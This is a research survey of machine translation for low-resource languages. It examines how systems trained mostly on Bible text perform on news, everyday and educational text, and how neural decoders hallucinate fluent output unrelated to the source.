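Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on increasing amounts of news to translate French into Bambara, and English into Igbo and Swahili. After fine-tuning on 2,500 sentence pairs, the models beat Transformers trained from scratch on far more data, most of it religious. For Igbo, that data included 415,000 religious sentence pairs.

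This comparison favours the news sentences, because the winning models had also been trained earlier on many other languages. A fairer comparison is between versions of M2M-100 that differ only in their fine-tuning data. The table gives average BLEU scores on news over all 16 languages.

| Fine-tuning data | Into the African language | Into English or French |
|---|---|---|
| News only | 15.4 | 17.7 |
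| Religious text and news together | 15.2 | 18.4 |
| Religious text, then news | 16.3 | 19.0 |
| Both together, then news again | 16.7 | 19.7 |

Compared with training on news alone, adding all the available religious text raised the average score by at most 1.3 points into the African languages and 2.0 points into English or French. Both gains came from the version that trained on news again at the end. Religious text can help with news if there is a lot of it, but languages that have only a Bible gain very little. The score from English into Setswana, which had 870,000 religious pairs, rose from 24.7 to 31.9, while the score from English into Luo, which had 31,000 Bible verses, rose from 11.5 to 12.0.

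Fine-tuning on news also lowered the model's score on religious text from 6.4 to 3.8 for translation from Hausa into English, although the score rose for some other languages.

### Everyday sentences

News is formal and full of names, which could explain some of the drop. But in two studies, scores for systems trained on religious text also fell steeply on simpler material.

Rowe and colleagues trained Guinea-Bissau Creole translation systems from scratch on about 36,000 religious sentences. The systems averaged 4.23 BLEU on dictionary sentences. Their validation scores measure performance on religious text, with separate figures for the Bible and the Jehovah's Witnesses magazine. The table averages four translation directions (from English and Portuguese into the creole, and back), with five training runs for each.

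| Training text | Bible | Magazine | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible only | 21.2 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Bible and magazine | 20.6 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| All sources, with 600 dictionary sentences repeated five times | 20.1 | 8.5 | 11.9 |

For systems trained on the Bible and the magazine, the score is 79 percent lower on dictionary sentences than on Bible verses. More surprisingly, the Bible-only systems did worse on the magazine, which is a Bible study resource, than on dictionary sentences about food and family. The magazine entries are whole paragraphs in modern language, while the dictionary sentences are short, so length and style probably mattered more than subject. An evaluator who reports a single "religious" score for the Bible and the magazine would miss a 20-point gap between them.

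No one has a large collection of everyday text in this language, so the score a well-matched system could get on the dictionary test is unknown. The system in the last row gives a lower limit. It recovers 7.6 of the 16.3 points between the Bible and dictionary scores, though some of that gain may come from learning the dictionary's format, since the native speaker's ratings improved little in a similar comparison. The small amount of data also lowers scores. An English-Spanish system that Koehn and Knowles trained on only about 0.4 million words scored 1.6 BLEU on news.

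In the second study, *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a German-English model on different training sets to translate Guarani Mbya into English. The title refers to the Bible's role in the colonisation of Indigenous peoples. About 8,000 people speak Guarani Mbya, mostly in the south and southeast of Brazil. The researchers tested the model on the Gospel of Matthew (970 verses) and on 300 sentences from dictionary examples, short stories and teaching texts.

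| Fine-tuning data | Sentence pairs | Everyday test | Matthew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New Testament without Matthew | 6,340 | 7 | 24 |
| Everyday text | 3,155 | 11 | 3 |
| Both | 9,495 | 15 | 28 |
| New Testament in 39 Indigenous languages | 162,225 | 6 | 16 |

Both models scored much lower on the kind of text they had not trained on. The Bible-trained model lost 71 percent of its BLEU score on everyday text, and the model trained on everyday text lost 73 percent on the Bible. Training on both raised the everyday score from 7 to 15, recovering 8 of the 17 points the Bible-trained model had lost.

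Some of the remaining gap probably comes from testing on Matthew, because the training data included Mark and Luke, which retell many of the same events. The scores are averages of single-sentence scores, so they are not comparable with BLEU scores from other studies. The single-sentence scores varied widely. The Bible-trained model averaged 24 on Matthew, with a standard deviation of 22.

Domingues and colleagues also trained models on smaller samples of the everyday text. A model trained on 1,000 pairs scored 7 on the everyday test, the same as the model trained on 6,340 Bible verses. On chrF, a model needed 1,500 pairs to match the Bible-trained one. Every model started from the same German-English system, so this comparison is better evidence that training on text similar to the test text helps than the comparison with Transformers trained from scratch. Adding scripture in 38 other languages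 did not help on everyday sentences.

### Schoolbooks and other educational text

There is much less evidence on educational text. The most detailed comes from *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT*, the study of Bhili. It fine-tuned separate copies of a small version of NLLB on schoolbooks, government text and news, then tested each copy on all three. The table gives chrF++ scores for translation from Bhili into Hindi.

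| Training text | Sentence pairs | Schoolbooks | Government | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbooks | 10,000 | 54.20 | 36.14 | 44.33 |
| Government | 34,000 | 33.40 | 60.09 | 58.04 |
| News | 64,000 | 32.26 | 50.98 | 61.40 |

The news model scored 61.40 on news and 32.26 on schoolbooks, a gap of 29.1 points. The schoolbook model scored 54.20 on the same schoolbook sentences, recovering 21.9 of those points. It was trained on 10,000 sentences and the news model on 64,000, so more training text cannot explain the recovery. The news score would have been a poor guide for someone planning to translate teaching material into Hindi.

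The size of the drop depended on the domains. On news, the government model scored nearly as high as the news model, 58.04 against 61.40, but on schoolbooks it scored over 20 points lower than the schoolbook model. Someone who tested the government model only on news might have wrongly concluded that it could handle other domains.

In the other direction, from Hindi into Bhili, training on the same kind of text as the test helped less. The news model scored 42.08 on news and 20.50 on schoolbooks. The schoolbook model raised the schoolbook score to 30.38, closing 9.9 points of the 21.6-point gap. It scored slightly higher on news (30.95) than on schoolbooks, so either the schoolbook sentences were hard to translate into Bhili or their references were hard to match.

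These figures are uncertain, partly because the schoolbook test has only 288 sentences. The results for English are even less reliable because the researchers machine-translated the English text from Hindi. The schoolbook model's score of 87.35 on schoolbooks from English into Bhili looks wrong, since it is almost three times the model's score from Hindi into Bhili. The table may contain a mistake, or some test sentences may have been in the training data, in which case the Hindi score of 54.20 may also be too high. chrF++ also agreed only weakly with expert ratings of individual sentences, with a correlation of 0.36 from Bhili into Hindi and 0.25 from Hindi into Bhili.

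*COILD* (Singh, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer and larger resource, including a test set for Indian languages in which 600 of the 2,000 sentences come from education. The researchers fine-tuned two multilingual models on new human translations from eight domains, and scores on the education sentences improved in nearly all language pairs. But they published the results for each domain only as changes in BLEU. A gain of five points could take a system from 5 to 10 or from 35 to 40, so the changes do not show whether either model translates education text worse than, say, government text.

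Human ratings could have filled this gap, but Singh and colleagues averaged theirs over all eight domains, so the published table has no figure for education. Two native speakers rated 50 sentences from each domain in most translation directions, on the same five-point scales for adequacy and fluency. Calculating expected quality in use requires ratings like these.

*CorIL* (2025), which describes another collection of Indian-language translations, reports that fine-tuned models translating from Hindi generally did worse on health text than on government text. It attributes this to specialised medical vocabulary. This is a domain gap, but without a comparison of different training sets it is not evidence of mismatch. Nyalang and Debbarma's Kokborok test includes documents about health, education and other subjects, but combines them in a single general score.

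Neither the Cherokee study nor the Guarani Mbya study measured translation quality separately for children's text. The Guarani Mbya study's everyday data includes 1,022 sentences from short stories, but these are traditional tales, and Domingues and colleagues scored them together with the dictionary and teaching sentences. There is therefore no reliable figure for how far the scores of a system trained on children's stories would fall on news or health advice, or for how well a system trained on scripture would translate a children's story.

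## How biblical wording and invented passages get into the output

The medical system that scored 1.1 on the Koran clearly failed, but the score doesn't show what its translations looked like. Errors on unfamiliar text range from one odd word in a usable sentence to a fluent passage unrelated to the source. People who can't read the source may notice the odd word but can't tell that the fluent passage is invented.

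### Unknown words and wrong senses

Müller and colleagues' counts showed that words missing from the training data are much more common outside the training domain. A neural system can still translate some of them correctly because it splits rare words into shorter pieces that also occur in other words. Koehn and Knowles compared a German-English news system's output with reference translations and found that it translated 60.1 percent of unknown words correctly, compared with 53.2 percent for a statistical system of similar overall quality. Many of the unknown words were names, which often only need copying.

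When splitting a word into pieces doesn't help, the neural system may output a plausible but wrong word. It split the German verb "einkesselte", used for police closing in on someone, into four pieces and produced "police stabbed him". The statistical system left the verb in German, so the reader could at least see that something was missing.

Unknown words can't explain the whole drop in scores on unfamiliar text. In Müller and colleagues' experiment, software text had the most unknown words but was far from the lowest-scoring domain. The statistical system trained on the same medical data lacked the same words as the neural system. It scored 21.4 on software, 4.3 points more than the neural system, but 5.5 points less on law. The two designs evidently handle unfamiliar text differently.

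A model can also mistranslate a word that is in its training data, because the word may need a different translation in a new domain. Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, repeats an earlier observation that parallel Bibles will help a system translate "arise!" and "Cain fought with Abel", but not anything specific to another culture. Adelani and colleagues used a model fine-tuned only on religious text to translate the Luganda sentence about Murasaki Shikibu, and the output contains several kinds of error. "In all the earth" is a correct translation of "in the world", but in biblical wording. "Scroll" is the wrong sense, since the sentence is about a novel. "Murshach Shikib" is a garbled copy of an unfamiliar name.

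A second version of the model trained on religious text and news together, and then on news again. Its translation was "Murasaki Shikibu wrote a complete book first in the world." The English is still clumsy, but the name is right and the translation now says she wrote a book instead of a scroll. In the Bambara sentence, the second version correctly produced three pillars where the religious-only model had produced three grasshoppers. It also corrected "la puissance du milieu" (the power of the middle) to "la transition." The news training sets had only about 4,100 Luganda and 3,300 Bambara sentences.

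Adelani and colleagues say that the religious-only model roughly captured the meaning but used biblical terms. That description fits the Luganda sentence but is too generous for the Bambara one, since nobody could work out from a phrase about a power of the middle on three grasshoppers that a transition rests on three pillars. The researchers chose the two sentences as illustrations and did not count how often such errors occurred.

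Bible-trained systems also make mistakes that don't sound biblical. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* reports a manual check of 100 random test sentences from a system that scored 39.97 BLEU on a test set drawn mostly from the Bible. The two most noticeable problems were in conversational sentences. The system replaced words with unrelated ones, turning "Today I will drink more water" into a sentence about drinking a little milk. It also changed tone or meaning, turning "Stop hanging out at night" into "No night exploration again?" The researchers published no counts, so it is unclear how common these errors were or whether Bible verses had fewer of them.

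The system also mistranslated Bible verses. For one verse, the reference reads "Give us help against the adversary, for the help of man is vain," and the system produced "Help the adversary, for the help of man is vain." The researchers list this among examples of the system's fluency and accuracy, although it turns a plea for help against the enemy into a plea to help the enemy. On its own, the sentence would score about 70 BLEU, because everything after its first word matches the reference.

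### Fluent output unrelated to the source

A reader can still trace the output to the source in all of these examples, except perhaps the last Tangkhul conversation. A hallucination is output that is at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source sentence. Koehn and Knowles gave a subtitle sentence, "Schaue um dich herum" (Look around you), to each of the systems they trained on different kinds of text.

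| Training text | Neural system | Statistical system |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |
| Medical | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 | Schaue by dich around. |
| Software | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |
| All five | Look around you. | Look around you. |

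Every row translates the same source sentence, so the differences come from the training. The medical system produced what looks like the title of an official document, and the Koran system produced a line of religious advice. Both would pass for real text from their training domains. The law system's output isn't English, so it doesn't count as a hallucination under this definition. Most of the statistical systems left German words in their output, which would give a reader reason not to trust it. The exception is "And you see", from the system trained on the Koran.

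Müller and colleagues found a longer invented passage in the output of their medical system. It translated "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it") as a statement that "pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment", with a reference to section 5.2.

To measure how often this happened, the study's main author rated translations of 100 random sentences from each domain without knowing which system had produced them. The sample also included the human reference translations, presented as if they came from another system. The rater saw both the source and the translation when judging adequacy, but only the translation when judging fluency. The table gives the share of translations that were inadequate but at least partly fluent.

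| Translation | Medical text | Average of the other four domains |
|---|---|---|
| Neural system | 2% | 35% |
| Statistical system | 1% | 4% |
| Human reference | 2% | 2% |

The 2 percent for the human references is roughly the background rate from rating errors, very free translations or badly matched pairs. The neural system did no worse than that on medical text, so someone who tested it only there would have had no reason to suspect that it invented a third of its output on other subjects.

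BLEU also would not have revealed that the neural system hallucinated almost nine times as often as the statistical system, because their average scores on the four other domains were almost equal. The statistical system more often failed on fluency. On the Koran, the rater found only 2 percent of its translations fluent, compared with 36 percent of the neural system's.

That percentage comes from only one rater, but a second study got nearly the same result. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained new systems on the same medical data and had two native German speakers rate the output. Depending on the training settings, 33 or 35 percent of translations in the other domains were hallucinations, compared with 1 or 2 percent in the medical domain. The raters agreed on adequacy in 82 percent of cases and on fluency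 in 66 percent, so the exact figures depend somewhat on who does the rating.

Both studies used systems trained on medical text. Neither counted hallucinations from a system trained on scripture, so the 35 percent figure does not measure how often a Bible-trained system hallucinates when translating news.

### How the decoder loses the source

The decoder, the part of a neural system that generates the translation, works much like a language model that also receives the encoder's vectors for the source sentence. With x for the source and y₁, y₂ and so on for the output tokens, the probability of a whole translation is

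P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Every factor after the first depends both on the source and on the output so far. Nothing in the formula requires each part of the source to be translated. A statistical system builds its output from stored pairs of phrases and has to account for all of the source, which is why it leaves unknown words in the text and seldom drifts away from the subject. In a neural system, Müller and colleagues suggest, an unfamiliar source can have the following effect:

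1. The encoder turns the unfamiliar sentence into vectors unlike any that the decoder met in training.
2. These vectors give the decoder little usable information, so the first word is partly a guess.
3. The next word depends on the weak source signal and on the guess. Since the guess is a normal way to begin a sentence in the training domain, the decoder has a strong basis for continuing it.
4. Each further word strengthens the pattern, and the output becomes a typical sentence from the training text.

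In an example from Wang and Sennrich that fits this account well, the medical system translated a Koran verse, "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner", which tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. The output was "Do not drive or use machines." "Do not" is a reasonable translation of "nicht", but the rest is a common warning in medicine leaflets and has no basis in the verse.

The usual way of training a system may make it more likely to follow its own output in this way. The training program adjusts the model to reduce a loss:

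loss = sum over all sentence pairs and all positions t of −log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the word at position t in the human translation. If the model gives this word a probability of 1, that position adds nothing to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.6. The words before position t also come from the human translation, even if the model would have produced different ones, a method called teacher forcing.

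During training, the model predicts each word using the preceding words of a human translation, but when someone uses the system, it has to use its own preceding words, which may be wrong. This mismatch is called exposure bias. The model was never trained to continue after a mistake, and it may have learned to depend too much on the preceding words because they were always right in training.

Repetitive text could make this worse. In a genealogy, a model can predict "of" after "became the father" without using the source, so it can reduce its loss by relying on stock phrases. Scripture has many such phrases, which would make it risky training text, but the experiments on exposure bias did not test scripture separately.

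### Testing the explanation

If the decoder stops using the source after the first few words, it should then assign about the same probability to an unrelated sentence as to the correct translation. Wang and Sennrich tested this with source sentences from outside the medical domain. They calculated the probability that their medical system gave to each word of the correct translation, and did the same for random sentences of equal length from the medical test set. The correct translations were clearly more probable in the first few positions, but after that the probabilities were similar.

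A hypothetical example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the first word of the correct translation has a probability of 0.2, the first word of an unrelated sentence has 0.02, and each of the nine remaining words in both has 0.5. The correct translation is ten times as probable as the unrelated sentence, entirely because of the first word. If the source still influenced the later words, the nine remaining words of the unrelated sentence might each have a probability of 0.25. The correct translation would then be 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 times as probable.

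With medical source sentences, the later probabilities followed a similar pattern, but the correct translation had a much bigger advantage at the start. The same system hardly ever hallucinated on medical text, perhaps because it seldom made the kind of bad start that would expose this weakness.

#### A wider search

Most translation systems use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial translations (the beam width) at each step and finally picks the complete translation with the best score. With a width of 1, the system takes the most probable word each time. A wider beam lets it keep a translation with an unlikely first word, which may end up with the best score. If later words are equally probable whether or not they relate to the source, a wider beam should produce more hallucinations.

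Wang and Sennrich found that it did. The table gives results on text outside the medical domain for a system with standard training and for one further trained with a method called minimum risk training.

| Beam width | Standard: BLEU | Standard: hallucinations | Minimum risk: BLEU | Minimum risk: hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 | 27% | 11.3 | 24% |
| 4 | 11.2 | 33% | 12.0 | 26% |
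| 50 | 9.4 | 39% | 10.9 | 32% |

When the beam width increased from 1 to 4, the standard system's BLEU score improved, but its hallucination rate rose from 27 to 33 percent. A developer choosing between these two widths by BLEU would have picked the one that produced more invented text. The rise could be chance, because the raters judged 500 translations per system at width 4 but only 200 at the other widths. The rise to 39 percent at width 50 is less likely to be chance, though few developers would use a beam that wide.

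The Tangkhul project had a similar result when it chose among candidate translations by averaging two models' scores. For the first verse of Genesis, one model gave "In the beginning, God created heaven and earth" a high score, but the other gave it a very low one. The method selected "God made the land of the heavens, and the land of the earth" instead. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* describes several such cases but does not count them systematically.

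#### Training on the model's own output

Minimum risk training removes exposure bias by using the model's own translations during training. For each source sentence, the program samples several complete translations from the model, compares each with the reference, and calculates

risk = sum over all sentence pairs and sampled translations of P(translation | source) × (1 − BLEU)

BLEU here is a smoothed score from 0 to 1 for a single sentence, and the probabilities of the samples are adjusted to add up to 1. The model reduces the risk by making its good translations more probable and its bad ones less so. Wang and Sennrich first trained their systems in the usual way, then continued with this method, using four samples per sentence.

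After the extra training, hallucinations outside the medical domain fell from 33 to 26 percent in one system and from 35 to 29 percent in another, both statistically significant. The German for "We found him" had been translated as "Do not pass it" and now became "We have found it." The translation of the Koran verse improved less. It changed from "Do not drive or use machines" to "Do not apply to dleugner", in which the last word is a broken copy of the German for "denier". Raters found this less fluent, but it no longer contains unrelated medical advice, and Wang and Sennrich consider it the preferable error.

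The improvement did not show up on the medical test, where the score went from 58.9 to 58.8 while the average for the other domains rose from 11.2 to 12.0. A developer with only a medical test set would have concluded that the method was useless.

About four fifths of the hallucinations remained, so exposure bias is at most part of the explanation. Minimum risk training also differs from standard training in rewarding whole sentences instead of single words, and the drop in hallucinations may partly come from that. Before this study, other researchers had argued that the effect of early errors on later words was overstated.

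Müller and colleagues trained a system so that the original German could be reconstructed from its translation, which should discourage the system from ignoring the source. Hallucinations fell from 35 to 29 percent. The drop is in the expected direction but could partly be chance, since raters judged about 400 sentences per system outside the medical domain. Two other techniques they tried had little effect, with rates of 33 and 37 percent.

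#### Measuring how much the source contributes

All of this is indirect evidence that the decoder neglects the source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the neglect itself. Their method starts from the model's prediction of a word and works backwards through the network, dividing the credit among the tokens that contributed to it. The shares always add up to 1:

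share of the source + share of the output so far = 1

The researchers applied this to English-French models. The first word depends entirely on the source, because no output exists yet, and the source's share then normally declines as the translation gets longer, even in good translations. When the researchers replaced the start of the translation with words from an unrelated sentence, even just one word, the source's share dropped sharply at every later position.

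The model with minimum risk training kept the largest share for the source after such a start. A simpler change that also helped was to replace 10 percent of the words in the human translations with random ones during training, so that the model sometimes had to continue after a wrong word. Replacing words in the source instead made the model rely on the source less. Adding wrong words to the preceding output therefore had the expected effect, which strengthens the case that exposure bias is a real cause.

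Voita and colleagues inserted the unrelated words themselves, and they did not use text from a new domain or count hallucinations. Their results show that a wrong start can weaken the influence of the source, but not how often an unfamiliar source leads to a wrong start.

They also found that models trained on more data relied on the source more. Their smallest training set had 1 million sentence pairs, over 30 times as many as a complete Bible. If the trend continues below that size, a Bible-trained system would make little use of the source, which would also be unfamiliar. An example from Koehn and Knowles suggests that it does. They gave an English-Spanish system trained on only about 0.4 million words a headline about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election. The output was fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. With 16 times as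 much training text, the output was recognisable, although it called the strategy Syrian instead of Republican. Too little data can therefore cause hallucinations, as can a change of domain, and languages that have only a Bible usually face both problems.

### Memorised and mismatched training pairs

Some invented passages are copies of sentences from the training data. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, studied how particular training examples lead to hallucinations. They used German-English data with 160,000 sentence pairs and trained ten models on different random parts of it. This let them estimate how far each pair had been memorised:

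memorisation value = average score on the pair when it was in the training data − average score when it was not

A high value means the models could translate the sentence only if they had trained on it. One memorised pair was the German "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" and the English "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble".

The researchers took the 100 most memorised pairs and 100 random ones, and put a common word in front of each source sentence, trying 30 different words. An extra word at the start should change a translation only slightly, so they counted a hallucination when the new output had almost nothing in common with the old one. When they used chrF to score translations for estimating memorisation, this happened for 51 of the memorised sentences and one of the random ones. The counts were 42 and 2 with BLEU, and 8 and 4 with a stricter measure that accepted only exact matches.

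This may be relevant to religious text, where some formulas recur often enough for a model to memorise them. However, the researchers did not test religious text, and the memorised examples they show are unusual sentences rather than frequent phrases. They also say the link between memorised and out-of-domain sentences still needs to be measured.

In a second experiment, the researchers deliberately added about 21,000 pairs to the training data in which the translation did not match the source, so that about 12 percent of the data was wrong. They then examined the translations of 21 sentences. The table gives German-to-English results for three ways of adding the wrong pairs, with BLEU scores on an ordinary test set.

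| Wrong pairs added | Test BLEU | Copies of a training sentence | Repeating loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different wrong translation | 33.75 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| 21 wrong translations, each attached to 1,000 different sources | 33.26 | 8 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different wrong translations | 34.03 | 0 of 21 | 16 of 21 |

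When many source sentences were paired with the same wrong translation, the model learned to produce that translation for other sentences too. It copied training sentences in response to eight sources it had never trained on. It translated a sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation in future as one about a football player's victory. When the 21 test sentences each had many conflicting translations in the training data, the model often repeated phrases such as "has been in the past" over and over.

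The ordinary test score moved by less than half a point in every case. The test sentences were unrelated to the wrong pairs, so the score did not reflect the damage. The effect was weaker from English into German, with two copies and ten loops. Twenty-one sentences are too few for reliable rates.

These results show one possible cause of invented passages, but they don't establish the cause in any particular Bible-trained system. The multilingual systems mentioned earlier also copied training sentences, even though their repeated translations were correct, so copying does not require wrong pairs. Looping also occurs without deliberate damage. A smaller Tangkhul model translated an instruction to make poles of acacia wood and cover them with gold as "You shall make acacia wood and acacia wood", and then repeated itself.

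Invented translations can also spread from one system to another, because developers who are short of parallel text often translate ordinary text by machine and add the result to their training data. Raunak and colleagues did this with 1 million English sentences, using their damaged models, and searched the output automatically for likely hallucinations. They found 7,280 from the model trained with repeated wrong translations and only 3 from the model trained with conflicting translations. The second figure is probably too low, because the search was poor at finding loops.

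### Google Translate's religious prophecies

In July 2018, many people noticed that Google Translate was turning nonsense into religious messages, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*. In an example from the technology site Motherboard, translating the word "dog" typed 19 times from Maori to English produced text that mentioned the Doomsday Clock and included the claim that "we are increasingly approaching the end times and Jesus' return". Repeating "ag" with Somali as the source language produced phrases such as "the sons of Gershon" and "the name of the LORD", along with measurements in cubits.

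Some users blamed ghosts or demons, and others suspected Google had trained the system on private messages. Google spokesperson Justin Burr denied this and said the service learned from translations on the web. He said nonsense input produced nonsense output, but declined to say whether the training data included religious text. After Motherboard sent Google an example, that translation disappeared from the service.

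Motherboard asked two researchers from outside Google to explain the output. Alexander Rush, then at Harvard, pointed to the neural system that Google had introduced a few years before. Rush said that such a system learns to produce text that looks like human language for any input, so very strange input can produce fluent output unrelated to it. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies noted that the oddest results came from Somali, Hawaiian and Maori, which have little translated text. Colbath suggested that Google might have trained the system on the Bible for these languages, and that the system might be repeating pieces of it. Neither researcher had access to Google's model or data, so both were reasoning from the output and from general knowledge of such systems.

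The Somali output supports the guess about the Bible, since Exodus 27:18 mentions a hundred cubits and Numbers 3:18 names the sons of Gershon. The Maori example must come at least partly from another source, because the Doomsday Clock dates from 1947. Modern religious writing, such as a magazine or a website, is a more likely origin.

Six months later, Macduff Hughes, the head of Google Translate, gave Google's explanation in an interview with The Verge (Vincent, 2019, *Google’s head of translation on fighting bias in language*). He said that such output usually appeared because the training data contained a lot of religious text. For some languages, Bible translations were the first translated material Google had found. When given gibberish, Hughes said, a model "picks out something that's common in the training data on the target side", so a model trained on legal documents would have produced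 legalese instead.

Hughes used "the target side" to mean the language of the output, which was English in the reported examples. English has plenty of text of every kind, but Google trained on whatever parallel text it could find for each pair of languages. For Maori into English, the relevant text is therefore the English half of the Maori-English data, much of which could be religious even though most English text is not.

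Hughes knew the system from the inside, so this explanation carries more weight than the earlier guesses. It is still general and includes no figures, such as a breakdown of the training data for Maori or Somali, and Hughes did not trace any of the published outputs to a training sentence. The journalists established that the service produced religious text from nonsense input, and Hughes confirmed that religious text was common in the training data for some languages. These findings give good reason to infer that the training data caused the religious output, but they don't prove it.

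Koehn and Knowles ran the closest thing to a controlled test, because they knew exactly what each of their systems had trained on. As expected from Hughes's explanation, the Koran system produced religious advice and the medical system produced an official title. But the law system produced "Sughum gravecorn" rather than legal language, so a system does not always fall back on typical sentences from its training data. The test also used a real German sentence as input, not gibberish.

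Later data makes it plausible that religious text made up much of what Google could find. Hutchinson describes an audit of an early version of MADLAD-400, a large collection of web text from 2022. The audit found significant amounts of Bible text for 141 of 498 languages and of Jehovah's Witnesses text for 37. This was not the data behind Google Translate in 2018, and the audit covered web text in general, not only translations. But it does show that religious writing is prominent in the web text available for many languages.

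In 2020 Google said that Translate had become more robust against nonsense input, according to the news site VentureBeat. Translate had previously turned a single Telugu character repeated many times into "Shenzhen Shenzhen Shaw International Airport (SSH)", for example, so nonsense input did not always produce religious text.

Invented output is more serious when it replaces a real sentence than when the input is nonsense, which is easy to recognise and rarely matters. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, describes a system that translated a sentence from a language with little training data into a fluent but unrelated English statement about a branch office of Jehovah's Witnesses in the United States. A web search for the English sentence found no match, so the system probably composed it from phrases in its training data, although it could have copied a training document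 that the search engine did not cover.

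## Whether pretrained models and large language models close the gap

Many of the worst results so far come from systems trained from scratch on one collection of parallel text. Such a system cannot learn a word like "ventilator" if its training data is all scripture. A pretrained model has already been trained on a huge amount of ordinary text in many languages before anyone fine-tunes it or uses it to translate.

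Pretraining should reduce domain mismatch because the model has already been trained on news, health advice and many other kinds of text in both languages, so it doesn't need to learn news vocabulary from the Bible. It needs the sentence pairs mainly to learn how the two languages correspond, and Bible verses may be enough for that.

This argument assumes that the pretraining text covers both languages. If a language has almost nothing online except scripture, pretraining helps only with the other language, which is usually English. The model still has to produce words that were not in its training data when it translates from English. When translating into English, it can write about any subject but has learned the source language only from scripture, so its mistakes may read as fluent English. The African results fit this account, since the three largest drops on news were in languages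 that M2M-100 did not cover.

### mBART and the languages it had not seen

Lee, Thillainathan and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, tested the argument on mBART, an encoder-decoder model pretrained to reconstruct damaged text in many languages. They fine-tuned it on several kinds of parallel text in ten languages and trained ordinary Transformers from scratch for comparison. They evaluated both types of model on text from the training domain and on Flores, a benchmark of general text. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English after training on 100,000 sentence pairs (50,000 for Sinhala).

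| Language | Pretraining text (million tokens) | Training domain | Transformer: training domain | Transformer: Flores | mBART: training domain | mBART: Flores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 242 | JW300 | 42.4 | 22.5 | 43.7 | 42.0 |
| Sinhala | 243 | Government | 23.9 | 2.7 | 38.8 | 9.2 |
| Xhosa | 13 | JW300 | 37.5 | 6.6 | 45.7 | 19.9 |
| Yorùbá | 0 | JW300 | 17.7 | 2.4 | 22.0 | 7.9 |

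Pretraining almost removed the gap for Afrikaans. The Transformer scored 47 percent lower on Flores than on JW300, while mBART scored only 4 percent lower. The drop shrank from 82 to 56 percent for Xhosa and from 86 to 64 percent for Yorùbá.

Lee and colleagues conclude that mBART is robust to domain differences, but its Sinhala scores make this hard to accept as a general claim. Sinhala had as much pretraining text as Afrikaans, yet mBART's Sinhala score fell by 76 percent outside the training domain. Lee and colleagues attribute the strong Afrikaans results to the language's similarity to English. The training text may also matter, because JW300 covers more everyday subjects than Sri Lankan government documents.

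A smaller experiment shows the benefit of pretraining more clearly. After fine-tuning on only 1,000 Bible verses, mBART scored higher translating Afrikaans into English on the general text of Flores (20.5) than on the Bible (13.4), the only kind of parallel text it had trained on. With the same 1,000 verses, however, the Yorùbá score on Flores was 0.2.

The study reports scores below 3 BLEU for languages that were both absent from the pretraining text and very different from the languages in it. In the main experiments, mBART never reached 2 BLEU on Flores for Kannada or Assamese. Irish was also absent but reached 12.3 into English after fine-tuning on 50,000 pairs of legal text, so absence from pretraining did not always lead to such low scores.

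### Adapting a Bible-trained model without new sentence pairs

A project whose only parallel text is a Bible may still have a dictionary and plenty of English text on the subject it needs. In *From Priest to Doctor*, Marashian, Rice and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned mBART on Bible verses, then used these extra resources to adapt it to translate English government and medical documents. The target languages, all missing from mBART's pretraining, were Croatian, Icelandic, Maltese and Polish, plus Ukrainian for government text only.

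The simplest method, DALI, translated up to 200,000 English sentences word by word with a dictionary and used the results as training data. Another method added dictionary suggestions to the source sentence, and the model could copy them into its output. A third continued the model's pretraining on English text with some words swapped for their translations. The table gives average scores.

| Method | Government: BLEU | Government: chrF | Medical: BLEU | Medical: chrF |
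|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible verses only | 0.85 | 18.97 | 1.29 | 18.28 |
| Dictionary suggestions | 0.84 | 18.73 | 0.96 | 17.47 |
| Continued pretraining | 2.88 | 18.62 | 6.10 | 22.16 |
| Word-for-word training data | 5.76 | 39.66 | 13.47 | 42.47 |
| All three methods | 5.43 | 39.32 | 13.26 | 41.92 |

Word-for-word replacement more than doubled the chrF score. Marashian and colleagues suggest it worked because the model trained last on government or medical sentences, whereas the models in the second and third rows trained last on Bible verses. Adding the other two methods brought no further gain on average.

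In one Maltese example, the English source says that if the other eye medicine is an ointment, it should be used last. Google Translate renders the Bible-only model's output in English as a sentence about "the other woman", who "should be punished in the end". The word-for-word model kept the eye medicine and the instruction to use it last, but changed the ointment to an infusion. Its Maltese also followed English word order and had many wrong word forms.

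In a human evaluation of 25 Polish government sentences, DALI similarly conveyed more of the overall meaning, but its grammar and fluency were still poor. The researchers warn against using these methods for medical advice.

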